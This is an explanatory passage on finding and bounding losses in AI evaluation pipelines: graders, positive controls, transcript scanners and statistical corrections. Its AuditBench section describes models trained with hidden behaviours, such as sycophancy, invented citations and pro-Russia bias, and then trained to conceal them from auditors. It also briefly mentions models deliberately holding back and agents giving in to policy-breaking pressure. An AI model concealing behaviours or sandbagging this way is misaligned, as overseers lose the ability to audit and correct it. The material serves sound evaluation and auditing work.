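Averaging scores across runs can hide a severe act that the judge detected. On Petri's scale, a model with 19 runs rated 1 and one rated 10 averages 1.45, the same as a model with 11 runs rated 1 and nine rated 2, although only the first model did anything serious. Slater and colleagues plot every run as well as the average, so readers can tell such cases apart.

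Pass-or-fail scores have the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire code branch can both get a zero. In 13 customer-service tasks they examined, a simulated user pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two had similar scores for repeated success on the wider benchmark.

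Collecting only one reply per prompt can also hide rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request 1% of the time, a single sample will usually miss it, but 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful reply. The grader's errors also accumulate, so it has to be accurate. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of replies will flag at least one in 100 for more than 99% of harmless requests. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each request, the attack success rate was 100% by keywords and 50% by the model grader. An evaluator who samples this heavily should have a person read the flagged replies, then report how many replies were harmful and how severe the worst one was.

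## Testing a pipeline for losses

People found many of the faults described so far by checking the raw outputs after a score looked odd. An evaluator can also look for losses deliberately. The easiest tests use the marks and logs of a finished run, and re-scoring its stored outputs takes little more work. Other tests need new material, new runs or many hours of reading.

### Warning signs in the marks and logs

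The evaluator can start by counting invalid responses, cut-off responses, failed requests and refusals, separately for each model and dataset. For agents, it also helps to count tool calls. When the AI Security Institute reviewed its transcripts, it found two agents that called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn. Several agents also gave up on difficult tasks at a high rate, and in about 30% of their messages they said in some form that they hadn't been given enough information. Counts like these show where to look, but they don't explain the failures. For example, an agent may complain of missing information because it is weak or because the task really does leave something out.

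Scores near zero are also worth checking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier model fails a task in all 100 tries, the task is usually broken. A model with only a 3% chance of passing each try would pass at least once in 100 independent tries about 95% of the time. The advice is less reliable for tests designed to be beyond current models, where a long run of zeros may be correct.

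Another warning sign is a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test, and only the two weakest get a certain question right. The correlation between the marks on that question and the total scores is −0.87. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this correlation should be positive if the test measures a single ability and a model's chance of answering each question correctly depends only on that ability and the question's difficulty.

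They used this statistic and two related ones to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Experts then confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions, depending on the benchmark. Earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions invalid, so a random check of that test would find about one bad question in 11. Revising the test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second.

Each statistic missed some invalid questions. None of them can flag a question that every model fails, because marks that don't vary can't correlate with anything. If a test measures several skills, a valid question can have a negative correlation. A fault that lowers one model's marks across the whole test, such as a badly chosen stop sequence, makes that model look weak without making any question look odd.

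### Re-scoring with a second method

The next test is to apply a second extractor or grader to the stored outputs and read the cases where the two disagree. Suppose a strict pattern credits 310 of 500 responses, a model-based grader credits 365, and both credit the same 300. The totals differ by 55, but the methods disagree on 75 responses, because the pattern alone credits 10 and the grader alone credits 65. If a person reads those 75 and finds that 4 of the 10 and 60 of the 65 are correct, the score becomes 364/500, or 72.8%, instead of the pattern's 62%.

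The person has read only 15% of the responses, and both methods could have made the same errors in marking the other 425, as happened with GPT-OSS on RedSage-Bench. The second method should therefore work as differently as possible from the first, and the evaluator should also read a few responses that both methods rejected.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give an example from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but they read the transcripts and found clear refusals it had missed because they contained none of these phrases. They replaced the search with a language model that sorts each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. If a detector reports only the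 cases it finds, they recommend also sampling the rest, because its false negatives are among them.

Re-scoring can't reveal losses from earlier steps, such as a confusing prompt.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case known to have the property, which the evaluator sends through the pipeline to see whether it is detected. The share of controls detected is the recovery rate. In a test for agents, the usual control is a reference solution, a piece of work known to be correct. Anthropic recommends one for every task, since it shows that the task is possible and that the graders can recognise a success.

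But a reference solution shows only that the graders accept one correct solution. METR found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. A reference solution that beat the target would have passed without revealing the fault, which affects only solutions that hit the target exactly. Some Terminal-Bench tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A developer who knows that location will probably save the reference script there, so the reference solution would not reveal the missing instruction.

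The same problem can affect comparisons between models. Suppose an extractor recovers 99% of correct answers that follow a template and 60% of those in free prose. Models A and B both answer 80% of the questions correctly, and each model's rate of template use is the same for right and wrong answers.

| | Answers that follow the template | Recovery rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 97.05% | 77.6% |
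| Model B | 40% | 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 75.6% | 60.5% |

The extractor causes the whole 17-point gap. If an evaluator tests it on 200 correct answers written in the template, it will recover about 198, and the evaluator will conclude that it works and report that A is much better than B. Controls have to resemble the cases the evaluator is worried about missing, which here are B's prose answers.

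The best source of such controls is the models' own responses. A person reads a random sample from each model, without seeing the pipeline's marks, and notes which answers are right. In a sample of 125 responses from B, about 100 will be right, and the pipeline will have credited about 76 of those. The sample has to come from all the responses, because a sample of only the credited ones would always give a recovery rate of 100%.

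Controls made from finished answers test only extraction and grading, so testing earlier steps requires controls that enter the pipeline earlier. A script that carries out the reference solution with the agent's own tools tests the environment as well as the grader. A few very easy questions, which every model should get right, test the prompt and the connection to the provider. But easy questions need little reasoning, so models can answer them within a token limit that cuts off their answers to most of the hard ones. Some controls should be negative, such as an empty reply or a plausible wrong answer, to check that the pipeline doesn't mark every answer correct.

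### Models with planted behaviours

An audit for hidden misbehaviour needs a larger control, a whole model trained to misbehave in a known way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench* from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

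To plant each behaviour, the team trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the team also trained them to conceal it. One method used only examples of good concealment, while the other, KTO, also penalised disclosure. Combining the two planting methods, two concealment methods and 14 behaviours gives the 56 models.

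An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator had ordinary chat access, alone or with one extra tool, and the team ran each setup 16 times per model. The table shows the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
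| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that makes replies begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded only about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it.

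Some tools helped the investigator identify one behaviour but made it worse at identifying another. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60 using chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators with access to Petri's results relied on them too much and explored less on their own. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

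The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and been trained on examples of concealment. It succeeded in an average of 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the KTO training. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who tested the text-continuation tool only on the easiest group would have measured a recovery rate of 86.6%.

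Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Some of the successful techniques also seem to work by eliciting the data used to plant the behaviour. For example, some models were trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator made them write a user's message, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed whom the planted behaviour concerned. A behaviour that didn't come from a concentrated set of examples might leave no such clue.

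On the other hand, training these models to conceal their behaviour may make them harder to audit than a model that misbehaves openly. The success rates also leave out false alarms, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. They are therefore recovery rates for this particular set of behaviours, and could be too high or too low for an unfamiliar model.

### Changing one step and running again

If the fault may lie before the output, the evaluator has to change the suspected step, keep everything else fixed and run the model again. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports such a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at the command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.01).

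Detecting smaller effects requires repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. By averaging five runs of each version, the evaluator could detect a change of about 2 points.

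Changing one step at a time can also miss losses that overlap. Suppose 30 correct answers are in responses that run past the token limit and would also end in a format that the extractor can't read. Raising the limit or repairing the extractor alone recovers none of them, but doing both recovers all 30. It is safer to start with the most generous version of every step and then tighten one step at a time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources this way. It ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they were likely to need, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit.

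The result of a test on one model may not hold for another. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. A higher score also doesn't prove that the change repaired a loss, because the change may have given the agent a shortcut. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for such shortcuts. At a minimum, the evaluator should read some of the runs that newly succeeded.

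### Reading transcripts

Reading a few failures from each model is quick enough to do on the first day. Anthropic's test is whether each failure seems fair, meaning the reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Reading hundreds of long runs systematically takes far more work, so it helps to choose them well. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or had tool errors, tasks where repeated attempts gave mixed results, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Suspiciously short successes are also worth reading, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

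The first of Kirgis and colleagues' four principles for this work is to decide what the reading is meant to establish, since a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety warning but not for a claim about how common a fault is. The second is to check that the log contains everything needed for the judgement. In the audit of computer-use agents, for example, the model judges found fewer grading errors without the screenshots. The third is to write down rules for labelling each run, then check the labels against human judgement on runs that weren't used to refine the rules.

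The fourth principle is to compare how often a label occurs in successes and in failures. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. But on two of the three, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, including the successful runs. A tool error in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure. Even when a label is much more common in failures, the problem it marks may not have caused them, because hard tasks can produce both.

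### Flawed tasks on tau-bench

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service test, using runs from 13 models. They first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to examine the logs, and checked every task by hand.

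The team found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the manual check confirmed 23, and Sonnet flagged 33, of which it confirmed 24. Every flawed task was flagged by at least one judge, but both judges also flagged the same seven sound tasks, so their agreement could not replace a human check. The manual check came after the judges' first results, which may have influenced it. However, a separate review by Amazon researchers agreed with it on 41 of the 50 tasks, when about 25 would be expected by chance.

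After the team excluded the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 (success in all five tries) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score nearly doubled because the number of tasks fell from 50 to 25, and the agents received no new credit. They passed the equivalent of 10.4 tasks before the exclusion (20.8% of 50) and 10.0 after it (40.0% of 25). The increase therefore doesn't support Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that the original test had brought out only about half of the agents' capability.

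The excluded tasks had contributed only 0.4 of a task to the average. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass five times in a row would have had the same effect, even if the tasks were sound but hard. The search also began with tasks that agents usually failed, which made a rise more likely.

The study is good evidence that failures on those 25 tasks reveal little about the agents, but it doesn't show how the agents would do on repaired versions. Their score on all 50 could be anywhere from 20%, if they failed every repaired task, to 70%, if they passed every one. The 40% figure is correct only if they would do as well on the repaired half as on the other.

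Measuring the gain requires repairing the tasks and running the agents again. Buchanan, Linderman and Re did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*, after finding defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points after the repairs. The defects had therefore lowered scores but hardly changed the agents' order (rank correlation 0.958).

### Automated scanners

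A scanner is a program that searches transcripts for signs of a flaw, often by giving them to a language model. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes scanners for four kinds of flaw and compares their results with human labels. Broken tools and unclear answer formats can cause a capable agent to fail, while access to the answers and answers that are easy to guess can let an incapable agent pass.

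The table shows the sensitivity of each scanner, which is its recovery rate for flawed runs, followed by its specificity.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A flag from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tools | 74%, 89% | 17%, 92% | 78%, 83% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 97% | 45%, 89% | 61%, 87% |
| Access to the answers | 70%, 84% | 42%, 95% | 75%, 80% |
| Easy to guess | 93%, 86% | 44%, 94% | 93%, 83% |

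Because flaws were rare, only about 16% of GPT-5.4's warnings about broken tools were right, even though its specificity was 89%. Its sensitivity for that flaw is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%, because people confirmed only ten cases. The human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have inflated the agreement.

Some of the errors came from missing context. GPT-5.4 often reported uninstalled software on CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing it is part of the task. It also mistook normal conversation with a customer on a version of tau-bench for an information leak. Before using a scanner on a new benchmark, an evaluator should therefore give it a description of how the benchmark works and measure its error rates again.

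Measuring those rates requires reading many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws per scanner, which would mean reading roughly 1,000 transcripts if one in ten were flawed. To have enough examples while developing the scanners, they altered some tasks to create flaws. They left these examples out of the reported error rates because artificial flaws may be easier to spot.

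Scanners are most useful for choosing what people should read. On CORE-Bench, they flagged a question about the colour of a line, where the grader accepted "blue" but rejected "light blue". They can also find patterns across more runs than anyone could read. Mohl and colleagues cite Wynne and Ududec's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), a review of 6,390 transcripts that found a model had used the answer-submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks. But a scanner can find only what appears in the transcript. If the fault is in the scoring code, the transcript may show correct work and no sign that it received a zero, so the evaluator still has to test the grader with known answers.

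## Bounding the loss and reporting the score

An evaluator who has tested a pipeline knows roughly how many responses it couldn't read and how often it marks a correct answer wrong. With a few assumptions, the evaluator can use these figures to put limits on the true score or to correct the reported one.

### Worst-case limits

Suppose a model responds to 1,000 questions. The pipeline marks 620 responses right and 300 wrong, and it finds no answer in the other 80. The score is 62.0% if none of those 80 contains a correct answer and 70.0% if all of them do. As long as the other 920 marks are correct, the true score on these questions lies between the two.

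*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this treatment of missing data to work by Manski in 1989. The width of the range always equals the share of missing results, here 8%. A single figure requires an assumption about the missing results. For example, if the invalid responses were right as often as the valid ones, the score would be 620/920, or 67.4%. The paper warns that such an assumption may greatly reduce credibility, and it is often false for invalid responses. Reading the 80 responses is usually a better way to narrow the range.

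The 300 failures may include grading errors too. Suppose a person checks a random 100 of them and finds 10 correct answers that the grader rejected. A different 100 would have given a slightly different count, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, allows for this:

(p̂ + z²/2m ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

Here p̂ is the share found in the sample (0.10), m is the sample size (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 5.5% to 17.4%, so between about 17 and 52 of the 300 failures were really successes. Adding 17 successes to the lower limit and 52 to the upper limit gives a range of 63.7% to 75.2%.

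This range assumes no false successes. If the person also checks 100 of the 620 credited answers and finds no mistakes, the same formula gives an upper limit of 3.7%, so up to about 23 of the 620 could still be wrong. The lower limit of the range then falls to 61.4%. The range now depends on two 95% intervals, so the chance that both are right may be as low as 90%.

All these limits apply only to the 1,000 questions in the test. To make a claim about questions of the same kind in general, the evaluator has to add sampling error, which widens the original range from 62.0–70.0% to about 59.0–72.8%.

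Comparisons between scores also need worst-case limits. If one model's score lies between 62% and 70% and another's lies between 66% and 69%, the first model could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 4 points better. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applied worst-case limits to 270 comparisons of how well models predicted people's answers when given different information about them. The direction of the difference was clear in 256 comparisons when the analysis allowed only for missing answers, but in only 102 when it also allowed for chance in which people took part.

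### Correcting for a grader's error rates

If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula can replace the range with a single estimate. Let θ be the true success rate. The observed rate is made up of real successes and of failures that the grader credits by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

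Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.98 passes 30% of responses. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.73, or 38.4%. At that rate, the grader would correctly pass 28.8% of responses (0.75 × 38.4%) and wrongly pass another 1.2% (0.02 × 61.6%), which adds up to the observed 30%.

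*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models used as graders. The paper simulates a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For most true success rates, the usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate. The interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

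That interval has to be wider, because the evaluator only estimates the judge's error rates from responses that people have also marked. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of responses the judge marked, Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong responses in the sample that people marked.

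Suppose the judge in the example marked 1,000 responses and people marked a random 200, of which about 77 were right. The corrected 38.4% then has a margin of error of 6.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for the uncorrected 30%. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the result is no more precise than the average of the 200 human marks alone, which also has a margin of 6.7 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least about 85%, even if it can mark unlimited responses. None of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

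A method called prediction-powered inference combines the human marks with the judge's. It starts from the average human mark and adjusts for how the judge's marks on the full test differ from its marks on the human-marked sample:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the full test − judge's average on the sample)

If people pass 38% of the sample, and the judge passes 28% of the sample and 30% of the full test, the estimate is 40% when λ is 1. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. When the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the older correction, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

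### When the correction misleads

For rare behaviours, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity, which a small sample can't measure precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of review comments. On pairs with known labels, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it had called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. But with only 94 labelled dissimilar pairs, the judge's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.0%, so the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%, or zero.

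Corrections based on smaller samples can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items models recommended were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper therefore kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

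The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled cases as on the test cases. It still works when the share of right answers differs between the two sets, as Lee and colleagues show, but not when the kind of answer differs. The extractor described earlier recovered 99% of answers written in a template and 60% of those in prose, and it gave a score of 60.5% to a model whose true rate was 80%. An evaluator who had measured recovery only on template answers would correct that score to just 61.1%.

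This mistake can reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
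| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human marks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates gave a worse estimate than the raw result, with an interval that clearly excluded the true value. This happened because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small J magnifies every error in the numerator, including the error from treating the two models alike. Here J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead by about 10 points.

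Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. Good values don't guarantee an accurate correction. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost level and these values looked fairly favourable for the same judge, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

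A simpler check is to count how many marks would have to change to erase a difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports one difference that would disappear if seven of 600 marks changed, and another that would take 50 changes. A reader can compare these counts with the grader's known error rate. A grader that gets 2% of marks wrong makes 12 errors in 600, more than the seven needed to erase the first difference.

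### Losses in series

When several steps each lose some successes, the losses combine. Suppose the token budget lets through 95% of a model's true successes, the extractor recovers 90% and the grader accepts 85%. If the losses are independent, the whole pipeline recovers

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.727

A model with a true rate of 80% would then score about 58%.

Independence means that a response lost at one step is as likely as any other to fail at the next. In practice, the same responses often fail at several steps. A rambling response, for example, is more likely both to reach the token limit and to put its answer where the extractor will miss it. The pipeline recovers 85% of successes if the three steps' failures overlap as much as possible, and 70% (100 − 5 − 10 − 15) if they don't overlap at all. A score of 58% could therefore mean a true rate from about 68% to 83%.

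The evaluator can avoid assuming that steps lose successes independently by measuring each step's recovery rate only on successes that survived the earlier steps. The product of these rates is the whole pipeline's recovery rate, even if several steps would discard the same successes. Running positive controls through the whole pipeline measures this overall rate directly.

Small losses compound quickly over many steps. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that nine factors that each preserve 95% of performance leave 63% of it, and nine that each preserve 90% leave 39%. They also multiply factors for real differences between set-ups, such as an older model, a simpler scaffold or no tools, and get about 12% of what the best system could do. They warn that this is an illustration, because the settings interact and one can make up for another. Four of the factors also include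 a change of model. For instance, the factor of 0.53 for a simpler scaffold includes a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### When nothing turns up

A safety test may find no harmful behaviour at all. Let x be the true rate of the behaviour, r the recovery rate and n the number of independent cases. The chance that the pipeline detects nothing is (1 − r·x)ⁿ, which for small rates is close to e^(−n·r·x). This chance falls to 5% when n·r·x is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

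x ≈ 3 / (n · r)

With 300 cases and a pipeline that detects every harmful case, the limit is 1%. If the pipeline detects only half of the harmful cases, the limit is 2%, and the evaluator needs 600 cases to get back to 1%.

The recovery rate is an estimate. If a judge found 10 of 20 positive controls, its true recovery rate could be as low as 30%, which gives a cautious limit of 3.3% for 300 cases. Repeated runs can also make n look larger than it is. Ten runs on each of 30 scenarios aren't 300 independent cases, because a model that behaves well once in a scenario is likely to do so again. In the worst case, every run of a scenario gives the same result, so the evaluator has only 30 independent cases and the limit is 10%.

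The formula can't be used if r is unknown. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked the work of agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but people confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help here, because it can't give a result above zero when the observed rate is zero. The paper concludes that a judge's reported defect rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. Even a measured r applies only to the kinds of failure included in the controls. If a judge can't detect one kind, r is zero for that kind and the formula gives no upper limit on its rate.

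### Judgments that run out of tokens

Worst-case limits can also show how much of a result comes from a grader that didn't finish. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) uses them this way in an audit of a mathematics metric. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. CoT-Pass@k counts a correct attempt only if a model judge also approves the reasoning, so the gap between the two should be the share of problems the model solved only with faulty reasoning.

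Each solution gets three judgments, and approvals have to outnumber rejections. The judge also has a token limit, and a judgment that reaches it without a verdict can't count as an approval, so sound reasoning may fail to get a majority even without a rejection. When Gemma 4 judged solutions by Qwen3.5 models, between 33% and 54% of its judgments ran out of tokens, depending on the benchmark.

For Qwen3.5 models that reasoned at length before answering, the average gap at k = 64 was 5.7 points. Taşaltı and colleagues then counted every unfinished judgment as an approval, which removed 92.7% of the gap and left about 0.4 points. The judge's token limit could therefore explain at most 5.3 of the 5.7 points, since some of the unfinished judgments would have ended in rejection. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the gap on the same solutions was 1.4 points before any such recount.

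Treating missing verdicts this way does not show whether the finished ones are right. In another part of the audit, the team took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. Three judges, not including Gemma 4, accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. A larger token budget would have let these judges finish more often but might not have made them notice the error.

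### Why a capability score is a lower bound

These bounds all depend on the outputs the model produced, so they don't cover what it would have produced with a better prompt, another tool or a larger budget. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the output limit to 65,536 tokens on 30 competition problems, the share that Qwen3.5 models solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 40.0% to 96.7%.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound. The result shows what one team achieved with its prompts, scaffold and training budget, and someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may get further. The paper proposes that developers publish the result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. The evaluator has to check for false successes first, because lucky guesses or leaked answers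 can raise a score above the model's real ability.

An average score can also be far below what the model can do at its best. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying a few long, realistic tasks in which people may step in to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In the paper's experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved the app. One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often the agent would manage it. The paper therefore recommends also reporting the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts, where the evaluator can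 afford it.

A budget curve that has levelled off rules out the token budget as the limit, but only for the prompt and scaffold tested. The agent may have run out of ideas that its tools allow it to try, and a better scaffold could make the curve rise again.

Training-based elicitation, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model on examples of the task, can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. It is particularly useful when a model refuses or deliberately holds back, because training can change the behaviour that hides the ability. However, the evaluator needs permission to train the model, and a gain is hard to interpret. If a model's score rises from 30% to 55% after training on a few hundred solved examples, the model may have had the ability all along or learned it from the examples. A similar gain in a weaker model trained on the same examples would suggest that the ability was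 learned from them.

The difference may not matter much for a safety assessment if an attacker could do the same training. Failure after training is stronger evidence of inability than failure after prompting. It still doesn't set an upper bound on the model's ability, because different examples or more training might have worked. To conclude from any of these results that the model can't do the task, the evaluator has to argue that nobody else is likely to try much harder.

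### Total evaluation error

A score would also have come out slightly differently with another reasonable prompt or judge. The usual error bars leave this variation out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds it in and calls the result total evaluation error. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

variance ≈ σ²(questions)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M + interactions

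for N questions, V prompts and M judges. Each σ² measures how much results vary from one question, prompt or judge to the next, and the interactions cover cases such as a judge that is harsh only on certain questions. Adding questions shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second or third.

Suppose 1,000 questions give a standard error of 1.5 points, and scores vary between judges with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one judge, the total standard error is √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.4 points. Using 100,000 questions would lower it only to 3.0, while averaging three judges' scores on the original 1,000 would lower it to 2.3.

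In Messing's analyses of safety ratings and political annotation, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so a reported margin of error of 2 points should have been between 4 and 7. On a sample of safety ratings from the AILuminate benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The largest design tested would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

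These shares differ between tests, so Messing recommends a small pilot with several prompts and judges to find out where the variation comes from. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but none was clearly separated after Messing allowed for differences between scaffolds.

Averaging over judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, and total evaluation error doesn't measure signal loss. In Messing's MMLU results, for example, four prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they gave one. Messing excluded it, but scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. An evaluator who had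 used only the fifth prompt would have got a low score with small error bars.

### What to report

A report should include the code, or at least all nine settings that Berriche and colleagues checked in their audit: the prompt template, the chat formatting, the decoding settings, the maximum output length, the stop sequences, the extraction rule, the scoring rule, the treatment of invalid responses, and the method of averaging. It should also give the exact model version, the test date, whether reasoning was on, and which tools and scaffold the model had. For agents, Kapoor and colleagues add the cost, every human intervention, and, where possible, the logs.

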